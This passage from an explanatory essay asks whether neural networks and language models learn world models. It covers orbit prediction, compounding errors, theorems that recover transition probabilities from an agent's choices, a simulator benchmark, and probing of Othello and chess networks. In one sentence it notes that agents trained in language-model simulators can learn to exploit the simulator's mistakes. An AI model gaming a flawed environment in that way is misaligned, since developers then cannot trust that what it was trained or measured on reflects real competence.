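Liu and colleagues then limited the network's memory to two positions. Newtonian physics needs no more than this for a planet around a known sun, because

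$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $M$ is the sun's mass and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. The last term is the effect of gravity. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse by eye, so the network has to compute something like this term. The results reversed: the probe now explained 99.9% of the variation in force and about 90% for the ellipse.

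The first failure therefore came from coarse inputs and a long memory, which made other solutions easier to learn, and wasn't an unavoidable result of learning by prediction. But the new experiment was also simpler, because all of its planets orbited a sun of the same mass, while the masses of the original suns varied tenfold. When the sun's mass is unknown, two positions don't determine the next one, so a network would need a longer memory to work out the mass.

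The Keplerian network, which had the longer memory, also predicted better, especially many steps ahead, because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points. Ranking the networks by error would put it first, although the network that computes forces is closer to Newton's physics.

### Is Kepler's model wrong?

For a single planet and its sun, Kepler's ellipses follow from Newton's laws. A network that fits the right ellipse and the right speed along it predicts the planet's position without error.

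We can use Newton's law to work out what would happen if the sun became heavier, but we can't do that with a fitted ellipse or the orrery described earlier. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model, and speculate that only a model of the mechanism will work in situations far from the training data. Kepler's model is still accurate for a narrower purpose, in the sense described in the previous section.

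Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy was wrong in a stronger sense than Kepler's model. It predicted the positions of the planets in the sky quite well, but as Teoh and colleagues recall, it also implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close to the Earth as at other times. The Moon would then sometimes look twice as wide, which it never does. This was an error about the system the model was meant to describe, whereas Kepler's model only leaves some questions about orbits unanswered. We can only tell which kind of failure a network has by testing more than the predictions it was trained to make.

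### From small networks to language models

The taxi, Othello and orbit networks are small by current standards, and each learned from one kind of data. They still show that a predictor *can* be right almost always and have a badly wrong model, since one example is enough. They don't show how common the problem is in large language models, which learn from far more varied text.

Direct evidence about language models is thinner. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of them. When asked for the force at the other times, the models mostly got it wrong. But the prompt called the forces "outcomes" and never mentioned force. The models' training text must have included Newton's law many times, so they may have failed because they didn't recognise that the numbers were forces.

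A world model written as a program can be inspected directly. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, descriptions of nine simple games. The models had to write each game's players, states, actions and probabilities as a program that planning software could use. Three attempts per model and game produced 135 programs. All but one ran and passed consistency checks, such as whether the probabilities added up to 1, but only 28 of those 134 exactly matched the researchers' own version. The average similarity score was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match.

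This experiment shows the same gap between passing an easy check and having the right structure. All 27 of Claude Opus 5's programs were valid, but only one matched the correct structure. Most of the errors on these games were additions. In one game, Claude Opus 5 allowed bids that the instructions had ruled out, and turned a compact game into one with 101 states. The experiment doesn't measure prediction errors, however, and a model that someone writes down on request may differ from the information they use in practice.

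### Is there only one correct model?

Every test in this section compares a system with a model that the researchers chose in advance. That choice is hardly controversial when the model is a street map, but Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that it limits anyone trying to discover what model a network uses, because their probe can only test models that someone has already proposed. A low score shows that a network doesn't rely on the proposed states, but it could be relying on others that work equally well.

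The similarity score in the study of written programs didn't depend on the names or order of the states, but it did depend on how finely a program divided the game into states. For example, a game in which two players bid at once can have one state for the whole round or a separate state after each bid. Djaffal and colleagues concede that their method penalises valid differences of this kind. One handwritten program that passed all the other checks scored only 0.68 for similarity. They also found that agreement varied more between games than between language models, and suspect that some of the game descriptions allow several reasonable versions.

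The 28 exact matches are therefore a lower limit on the number of correct programs. Some of the other 106 are plainly wrong, like the one with the forbidden bids, but others may describe the same game in more or fewer steps. One could separate the two by checking whether each program behaves like the reference from every state, regardless of how many states it has or what they are called. Djaffal and colleagues plan such a comparison.

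## What does success or failure over many steps imply about the model?

A predictor that is right 99% of the time at each step can still fail most long tasks. If each step fails independently with a probability of 1%, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%.$$

Small errors add up over long tasks, so these tasks can reveal differences between predictors that look identical when tested one step at a time. Long tasks also make failures harder to interpret, because a system that fails 63% of them may still have a nearly accurate model.

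### LeCun's argument against writing one token at a time

Language models write one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, argues that this dooms them. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

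$$(1-e)^n,$$

which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. Training can make $e$ smaller but not zero, so LeCun thinks that only a major redesign would fix the problem. He wants systems to plan an answer in an internal representation before they turn it into words.

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether a model that went wrong might return to the truth, since the truth is common in the training data. LeCun said no. He thinks training can cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining questions are too varied to cover.

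The formula is correct under its assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) calculates that the chance of a fully correct text halves about every 70 tokens if $e$ is 1%, and about every 700 if it is 0.1%. By the same formula, a system that gets half of its 10,000-token answers completely right would need an $e$ of about 0.007%. Long correct answers therefore show either that $e$ is tiny or that the assumptions are wrong.

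*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the assumptions are wrong. Modern language models write coherent texts of many pages and often correct themselves partway through, which doesn't fit a constant risk of irreparable error. The paper's explanation is that most tokens carry little risk and a few key tokens determine whether the text stays coherent. But concentrating the risk in a few tokens doesn't by itself make a text more likely to stay coherent. If 10 tokens in a text of 1,000 each have a 10% chance of ruining it, the text stays coherent with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$. Spreading the same total risk evenly gives $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$. Key tokens weaken LeCun's argument only if their number grows more slowly than the text's length.

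### When errors depend on one another

If errors at different steps are not independent, the error rate per step hardly constrains the success rate of the whole task. Suppose a system attempts a 100-step task many times, 1% of all its steps are wrong, and an attempt succeeds only if every step is right. The success rate could be anything from 0% to 99%. It is 99% if the errors are concentrated in as few attempts as possible, because one attempt in 100 is then wrong at every step and the rest are flawless. It is 0% if each attempt contains exactly one error.

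Miranda suggests testing a model in which errors are repairable. At each step, a system that is on track goes off track with probability $e$, and one that is off track returns with probability $r$. If it starts on track, its chance of being on track after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}(1-r-e)^n.$$

With $e = 1\%$ and $r = 20\%$, this settles at about 95%, however long the task is. Without repair ($r = 0$), it falls to 37% after 100 steps and to almost zero after 1,000. Repair helps only if the scoring rule allows it. A proof that contains a mistake and then a correction may still be acceptable, but a chess program can't take back an illegal move that has already lost it the game.

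An outside checker can help a language model repair its errors. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, so the model can discard a faulty step and try again. If the checker catches every error and the model gets two independent attempts at each step, a 1% per-step error rate falls to 0.01%, and 100 steps all succeed 99% of the time. Miranda proposes comparing these mathematical models with real success rates at different lengths, but reports no results.

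Dependence can also make things worse. Once a language model has written that a queen was captured when it wasn't, its later moves may be sensible for a board without the queen. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this effect with a simple formula, in which earlier errors raise the failure probability at step $t$ from its starting value $q$ to

$$q(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

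With $q = 1\%$ and $c = 0.02$, the risk at the hundredth step is about 7%. The formula is only meant to be qualitative, and nobody has fitted $c$ to data.

An arithmetic experiment gives some evidence of the effect. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so it should be the easiest digit to get right. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that two language models often got it wrong when they wrote out the whole product. They did better, and were more confident, when given the correct earlier digits. The paper suggests that the models' internal activity reflects the errors in the earlier digits, and that the models then continue the text in the same faulty way. If so, some later errors come from the earlier wrong digits and not from a lack of information about multiplication.

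*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that snowballing errors show how a system can fail to carry out a plan even if it has learned the right one. In the terms used earlier, these are failures of performance, and they may leave the system's competence intact. For our question, this matters more than the exact shape of the curve.

### What one mistake can cost

*Imitation learning*, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert, has a precise result about the cost of mistakes. Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. In the situations that the human gets into, it chooses a different action with probability $\epsilon$. The drive has $T$ steps, and each costs between 0 and 1 point depending on how badly it goes. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that

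$$\text{network's expected cost} \le \text{human's expected cost} + T^2\epsilon.$$

Until its first mistake, the network is in the same situations as the human. The chance that the first mistake comes at a given step is at most $\epsilon$. After that mistake, the network may be in situations that the recordings never covered, so it could lose a point at every remaining step, up to $T$ points. Each step therefore adds at most $T\epsilon$ to the expected loss, and adding this up over the $T$ steps gives at most $T^2\epsilon$.

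Doubling the length of the drive can quadruple the extra cost. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows up to 10 extra points over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps it allows 1,000, which is the maximum possible, so it guarantees nothing. If the network always recovered within five steps, and its error rate stayed at 0.1% in the situations it got itself into, the extra cost over 1,000 steps would be at most $5 \times 1000 \times 0.001 = 5$ points. We can't tell from the error rate on the human's own drives which case applies.

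The usual remedy is to let the learner act and have an expert show what to do in the situations the learner reaches. The taxi detours and the orbit network's noisy training data, described in the previous section, deal with the same problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) conjectures that language models rarely correct an error right away because their training text contains few examples of an error followed immediately by its correction.

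A similar bound, the *simulation lemma*, applies to planning with an inaccurate model. It goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh on reinforcement learning. Suppose that for every state and action, the model puts at most $\epsilon$ of the probability on the wrong next states. (In the first section's example of the vacuum cleaner on a thick carpet, this was 0.05.) If each step earns between 0 and 1 point and the model has the rewards right, then for any plan of $T$ steps

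$$|\text{predicted value} - \text{true value}| \le \epsilon\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

Each transition adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ times the points still to be earned, so the maximum total error again grows with the square of the plan's length. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the model's estimate can be off by at most 0.45 of 10 points for a 10-step plan, but by up to 49.5 of 100 points for a 100-step plan. An agent that follows the plan its model ranks highest may fall short of the best plan by up to twice this error, because the model's estimate could be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one.

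Both results are upper limits, and the loss may be far smaller. As the discussion of value equivalence showed, a model can have a large error without causing any loss. Still, a spoiled plan doesn't show that the model was badly wrong at any single step, since an error of 1% per step is enough to spoil a long plan.

### Does control require a model?

Success can also be used to argue that a system has a model. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 *good regulator theorem* supposedly shows that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, such as a thermostat.

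Richens and colleagues explain why the theorem shows much less. Under several strong assumptions, it proves that a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby call this pattern of responses a model, but the response could be the same in every state. For example, a lamp left on in a windowless cellar keeps it lit day and night without any information about the time.

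To rule out such cases, we need tasks in which the right action changes. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that keeps making good decisions when someone interferes with its environment. Suppose the agent uses a barometer to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because low readings are correlated with rain. If we tell it that someone has jammed the needle at "low", a robust agent will ignore the reading, whereas a system that had learned only the correlation would still take the umbrella. The robust agent's choices therefore contain information about what causes what.

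They also contain probabilities. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying exactly when the chance of rain is above 50%, and the natural chance of rain is $q$. We tell the agent that a rain machine will soak the street with probability $p$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain becomes $p + (1-p)q$. If we raise $p$ and the agent starts to take the umbrella at $p = 0.375$, then $0.375 + 0.625q = 0.5$, so $q = 0.2$.

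Richens and Everitt prove that this works for almost all decision problems of the type they study. An optimal agent's choices under all such interventions determine the whole causal structure and all the probabilities that matter for its success. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, we can recover an approximate causal model whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, though it may lack weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal choices after an intervention.

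The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This holds for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for driving or chess, where each action changes the situation the agent faces next.

### Reading probabilities off choices

Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem covers agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent has at least two actions, always sees the current state, and can get from any state to any other. The goals vary, but the environment stays the same. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between such sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

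The *failure rate* $\delta$ is the most that the agent's chance of reaching a goal can fall short of the best achievable chance, as a fraction of that best chance. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 50% reaches it at least 40% of the time. The theorem requires this limit to hold for every goal up to depth $n$.

Choices can reveal a probability. The vacuum cleaner on the carpet, for example, advances with probability 0.9 when it drives forward. Suppose we don't know this number and can only give the vacuum cleaner goals. We ask it to drive forward ten times, returning to the same spot after each attempt, and to choose beforehand whether it will advance at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. It succeeds if its choice comes true.

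| $r$ | Chance of advancing at most $r$ times | Chance of advancing more than $r$ times | Better choice | Could an agent with a failure rate of 50% choose the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 93% | More than 7 | No |
| 8 | 26% | 74% | More than 8 | No |
| 9 | 65% | 35% | At most 9 | Yes |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | At most 10 | No |

An optimal agent switches from "more than" to "at most" when $r$ reaches 9, so we estimate the probability as 9/10. An agent with a failure rate of 50% may fail often, but it can choose the worse option only if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could therefore choose wrongly at $r = 9$, where the chances are 35% and 65%, but not at $r = 8$, where they are 26% and 74%. It switches at 9 or 10, so our estimate is 0.9 or 1.0.

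More attempts give a finer estimate. For the true probability $P = P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

We can derive this from the example. Let $N = n-1$ be the number of attempts. The two options have probabilities that add up to 1, so an agent can choose the less likely one only if its probability is at least $(1-\delta)/2$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the number of successes differs from its average, $NP$, by $k$ or more with probability at most $NP(1-P)/k^2$. A wrong choice at a distance $k$ from the average is therefore possible only if

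$$\frac{1-\delta}{2} \le \frac{NP(1-P)}{k^2},$$

and solving for $k/N$ gives the bound.

For $P = 0.5$, the largest possible error is as follows.

| Depth | No failures | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% | Failure rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | No limit | No limit |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | No limit |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

("No limit" means that the formula gives more than 0.5, and even a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than that.) An agent with a 50% failure rate at depth 101 must have a model accurate to within 0.10. If the failure rate at that depth is 90%, the bound is 0.22, the same as for an agent that never fails at depth 11. So a system that often fails can still be shown to have a fairly accurate model if its tasks are long enough.

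At depth 101, badly wrong choices almost always fail. If $P = 0.5$, the chance of more than 60 successes in 100 attempts is about 1.8%, and the chance of at most 60 is about 98.2%. An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate must succeed about 9.8% of the time, so it can't choose the option that requires more than 60 successes.

The comparison is between guarantees, not actual errors. The formula is loose when there are no failures, because the real error then shrinks roughly like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

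### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the agent's choices encode a model, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions. By the broad definition in the first section, the table contains a world model, because one can derive the transition probabilities from it. Li and colleagues' definition concerns a network's internal activity, so the theorem doesn't show whether an agent has a world model in that sense. It also has no bearing on whether the agent understands anything.

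The agent may have no information about rare events either. For a transition with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the error bound at depth 101 with a 50% failure rate is about 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. If the event is a fall down the stairs, the vacuum cleaner's owner may care about it more than about any other transition.

Short goals reveal nothing at all. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it has to reach with its very next action without its choices putting any limit on the transition probabilities. To choose the better of two actions, it needs to know which has the higher chance of success, but not whether the chances are 90% and 60% or 51% and 50%. (This result is about systems that only choose actions. A predictor that gives a probability for each next state has stated its transition probabilities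 outright, so we can check them directly.)

The most demanding condition is that the failure rate must stay below $\delta$ for every goal. The proof uses only a small selection of goals, but completely failing any one of them gives $\delta = 1$ and makes the bound useless. Real systems are often excellent at some tasks and very poor at others. Richens and colleagues tested such an agent in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals at every depth. A simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent could handle deeper goals.

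### Average failure and hidden states

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version of the theorem for average failure rates, which also allows the agent to choose at random. For one setting of an adjustable constant in the theorem, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt{n}} + 1.5\,\bar{\delta},$$

plus a term that shrinks like $1/n$, where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average failure rate over the test goals. With $n = 10{,}000$ and an average failure rate of 2%, this is about 0.05.

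The second term doesn't shrink with $n$, so long tasks no longer make up for frequent failure. A better proof wouldn't change this. Suppose an agent always chooses "at most $r$", whatever the goal. If $P = 0.5$ and the values of $r$ are spread evenly from 0 to $n$, it does almost perfectly on half of the goals and fails on the other half. Its average failure rate is about 50%, but its choices contain no information about $P$. The surprising result about systems that often fail therefore needs a guarantee for each goal, which a benchmark score of 50% doesn't provide.

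Nayebi also deals with agents that can't see the whole state, a case that Richens and colleagues left open. Here the agent bets on whether some observation will follow a given series of actions. A low average failure rate means that it rarely takes the wrong side of a bet, unless the odds are close to even. But these bets don't reveal the underlying probabilities, since an agent should bet on an event whether its chance is 60% or 90%. To distinguish the two, one can offer a choice between the event and a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the recovered probability is at most

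$$2\bar{\delta} + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

Ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 1% give 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.15. With one lottery, the typical error can be as large as 0.5 even if the agent never fails.

Hidden states also make memory necessary. Nayebi proves that if an agent's memory doesn't distinguish two histories that call for opposite bets at good odds, the agent must lose some of those bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for an agent that starts in one of several environments without being told which. For example, if the vacuum cleaner has to turn left at a doorway in one house and right at an identical doorway in another, and it does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at the doorway must usually differ between the two houses. This result concerns how the agent represents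 the present state, whereas the 2025 theorem concerns how states change.

Even perfect success is limited evidence about an agent's world model. Nayebi shows that exact transition probabilities aren't enough to determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. If the vacuum cleaner got stuck while driving slowly, its chance of getting stuck at full speed doesn't tell us whether it would have got stuck at full speed that time. More generally, no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish states that none of its goals test.

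### Language models as simulators

Nobody has measured a language model's failure rate on the complete set of goals that these theorems require. Researchers can test more directly whether a language model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. This matters to developers who train AI agents in environments that language models simulate, because an agent can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

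*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 such predictions in programming, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Given a record of earlier actions and responses, the model predicts the result of one new action. The researchers compare its prediction with what happened when they ran the action in real software. They work for Patronus AI, whose own simulator came 19th.

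The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.6% of the items right, and the next best, Grok 4.6, got 28.1%. There were 631 items that no model solved. The results depend heavily on how far an action's effects reach, which the benchmark divides into four levels.

| Level | What the action changes | An example from a library's database | Average success of the 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Looking up when a book is due | 43.5% |
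| L1 | One thing that the action names | Correcting a book's title | 27.1% |
| L2 | Two or more things that it names | Swapping the shelf numbers of two books | 27.5% |
| L3 | At least one thing that it doesn't name | Closing an account, which also cancels its reservations | 5.1% |

The models could have predicted most values correctly and still had a success rate of 5.1%, because an answer fails if a single value in it is wrong, and many L3 answers are long. For example, a model with an independent 94% chance of getting each of 50 values right would get the whole answer right only about 4.5% of the time. Saban and colleagues also count refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.3% overall but refused 675 items, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks. It was right on about 45% of the items it answered, although those may have been easier than the ones it refused.

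The benchmark doesn't directly measure how errors compound, because every item starts from a correct record and requires only one prediction. The models averaged 11.4% success when the answer depended on something more than 40 turns back, compared with 42.3% when it depended on more recent information. But the two groups contained different kinds of items. The gap disappeared when Saban and colleagues compared items built in the same way, so distance alone may not be the cause. Nearly all L3 items were long audits of hidden information, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an action's reach from the other difficulties.

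One of these audits traced a wrong decision in a long calculation to an error in tracking the state. The models had to decide whether to allow certain requests, using formulas given in the first action, 720 turns earlier. The formulas depended on a number that changed 49 times along the way and never appeared in the record. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 got 262, applied every formula correctly to that value, and reached the wrong decision.

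GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of the 76 audits of this kind. If each audit involved 49 updates that built on one another, and errors were independent, its 74% success rate would correspond to an error rate of about 0.6% per update. The real rate could be quite different, since an update that replaces the number outright would erase earlier mistakes.

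## What do illegal moves in chess and Othello show?

Board games have become the standard test of whether a network keeps track of a changing state. An illegal move is always a mistake, so the rate of illegal moves includes no irreducible error. Researchers also know the true position at each point in a game, so they can look for a record of it inside the network and check whether that record is correct.

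Much of this work uses Othello, which is played on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who has no legal move must pass. Because a disc can change colour many times, the list of moves doesn't directly show whose disc is on each square.

### A network that learned from lists of moves

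Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello. Its input was the list of moves so far, each written as one of 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four in the centre start occupied). Nothing in the input indicated that the symbols stood for squares, which squares were neighbours, or that there were two players. The researchers then gave it the beginnings of new games and counted how often its top choice was illegal.

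| Training | Illegal top choices |
|---|---|
| None | 93.29% |
| About 112,000 championship games | 5.17% |
| 20 million random legal games | 0.01% |

The two trained networks differ in both the amount and the kind of data they had. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models and several amounts of data. Their version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, chose illegal moves 13.6% of the time after 200,000 random games and 10.4% after two million. Its rate fell below 0.1% only with the full set, and the other six models also got below 0.1% with that set. So the rules aren't easy to learn from random games, since the near-perfect record took millions of them.

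Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT had memorised its training games. Othello has only four possible first moves. They removed every game that began with one of them, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on 20 million of the rest. It still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never encountered. The network therefore wasn't just recalling whole games, but it could still have used shortcuts, because the same patterns of discs turn up in games with different openings.

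### Reading a board off the network

Li and colleagues next trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty, using only the network's internal activity. A linear probe just takes weighted sums of the activity. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network in its own right. These are the lowest error rates that each kind of probe reached at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
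|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she wasn't impressed at first, because a nonlinear probe is powerful enough that it might compute the board from a compressed copy of the move list. The untrained network is a partial control, since its activity also carries information about the moves and the same kind of probe did badly on it. But training might have put the move list into a form from which the probe can compute the board more easily.

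In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of this doubt by labeling each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe could read the board with 99.5% accuracy. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. The new labels suit the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when it is stated in terms of a player's own discs and the opponent's. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, yet a linear probe reads the board poorly when the labels are black and white.

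Even a high probe score should be compared with a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how accurate a classifier could be using only who had placed a disc on each square, and when, without computing which discs had changed colour. It got about 80% of squares right, whether the discs were labelled black and white or "mine" and "theirs". The linear probe for black and white got 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" got 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

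The probe's accuracy is not the same thing as the accuracy of the network's model. If a probe is right about each square 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right in only

$$0.995^{64} \approx 73\%$$

of positions. Othello-GPT names a legal move far more often than that. Perhaps the errors cluster in a few positions, or fall on squares that don't affect the top choice. The probe may also misread activity that the rest of the network uses correctly.

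### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can find information that a network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore stopped Othello-GPT partway through its computation and adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They then let the network finish and took as many of its highest-ranked moves as there were legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors both the illegal moves in this list and the legal moves missing from it.

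When judged by the altered board, the network's choices averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. The researchers repeated the test with altered boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second test is better evidence because no training game could have contained these boards, which means the network couldn't have got the answer from a remembered sequence.

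The edits worked best when the researchers repeated them at several layers, because later layers partly undid a single change. In their 2025 paper on the definition of a world model, Li and colleagues compare a transformer's activity to scratch paper, on which successive layers write and read the board at the same time. They add that editing one layer also had some effect. Othello-GPT's board therefore affects what the network does, which meets their condition for a causal world model.

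### Do many local rules amount to a model?

In a 2024 blog post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Jennifer Lin and colleagues studied how the network works out the state of the board and found many separate rules for small areas. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) quote one of them in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then the discs on B4, C4 and D4 belong to the player who just moved. This is often right, but if D4 is empty and A4 was legal because of a diagonal, the discs on B4 and C4 don't change colour. The network gets the board right by combining many such rules, which correct one another.

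Mitchell thinks this makes Othello-GPT's model more like Ptolemy's epicycles than an orrery. She wants a world model to be compressed and adaptable, but these rules wouldn't help on a 10-by-10 board.

However, a list of local rules can be exactly right. If $d$ squares lie beyond an empty square in some direction, a move on that square can trap a line of 1 to $d-1$ discs, which makes $d-1$ patterns. Adding these up over eight directions and the 60 playable squares gives 960 patterns. These patterns cover every way a move can be legal and determine which discs change colour. A single layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons that could act as detectors, enough for one per pattern.

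Singh and colleagues found that short rules described 913 of those 2,048 neurons well. They picked a square that was legal because of one pattern and switched off the neurons for that pattern. For squares outside the centre, this cut the network's probability for the move to below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases. When the same square was legal because of a different pattern, switching off the same neurons had that effect in only 8% of cases. The neurons do roughly what the rules describe, but in most cases other parts of the network made up for their loss. Singh and colleagues also cite work that found a more general mechanism for passing on changes of colour, so the network doesn't rely on local rules alone.

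The local rules explain how the network computes its internal board, but that board is still real, because later layers use it however it was computed. Mitchell's objection applies better to how general the model is. No one claims that Othello-GPT is accurate on a larger board, and the network has no symbols for the extra squares.

Within that range, the network is still less reliable in some positions. Garg found that its top choice was legal in 99.94% of positions, but in only 98.67% of those that followed a pass. The input doesn't mark passes, so the network has to infer them from the position. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. A program that sampled moves from the network's probabilities would choose an illegal one about once in 14 tries at that point,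 even though the top choice is nearly always legal.

Yuan and Søgaard also asked their models for two moves at a time. They describe this as a test of strategic planning, but a player needs no strategy to make two legal moves. Even with the full set of random games, the error rates rose from under 0.1% to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If each move had an independent error rate of 0.1%, only about 0.2% of pairs would contain an error. The result suggests that the models' accuracy depends partly on how the researchers ask for moves.

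### Networks trained on chess

Chess has more kinds of pieces than Othello, and its rules depend on more of the game's history. In an early experiment, Feldman and Bucchiarone (*Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, 2020) turned about 23,000 chess games into English sentences and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them. The model made some illegal moves but never named a square that doesn't exist. The researchers then linked the squares that its moves connected, and a standard layout program arranged them into something much like a chessboard. This is evidence that the model had learned which squares are near each other, but not that it tracked where the pieces were in any particular game.

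Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues addressed that question more directly in 2021. Li and colleagues credit them with showing that a network trained on chess games predicts legal moves accurately and appears to track the board. In 2024, Adam Karvonen examined a network trained to predict real chess games one character at a time. About 99.8% of its moves were legal, and linear probes read the contents of the squares with about 99% accuracy. As with Othello-GPT, editing the network's internal board changed its moves to match.

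If errors are independent, the chance of 40 legal moves in a row is

$$0.998^{40} \approx 92\%.$$

About one game in 13 would therefore contain an illegal move, even though the network has an internal representation of the board that researchers can read and edit. An observer who saw only one of these games might reasonably suspect that the network had no such representation.

### Language models that weren't built for chess

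General language models learn chess from whatever games and commentary are in their training text. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gives the share of each model's moves that were legal at the first attempt, including models from November 2026. Many earlier models appear both with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer). The comparisons below use each model's highest listed thinking setting, with 17 to 68 games per entry. The figures in brackets are the chances of 40 legal moves in a row if errors are independent.

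| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.7% (89%) | 96.1% (20%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.7% (89%) | 97.5% (36%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.8% (27%) | 93.1% (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.2% (21%) | 90.1% (2%) |

Reasoning cuts illegal moves by about a factor of ten for the two older GPT models and by less for the others. The newest models have results only with reasoning. GPT-6 Astra made 99.5% legal moves over 61 games, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.8% over 13, and Claude Fable 5.2 98.2% over 11.

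GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in 2023, doesn't reason before answering, yet 99.6% of its moves were legal, compared with 47.8% for its close relative, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each figure comes from more than 100 games. A legal move isn't necessarily a good one. A program that picks legal moves at random scores 100% on this measure, but the benchmark gives it a rating of 400, the lowest possible on the chess site Lichess.

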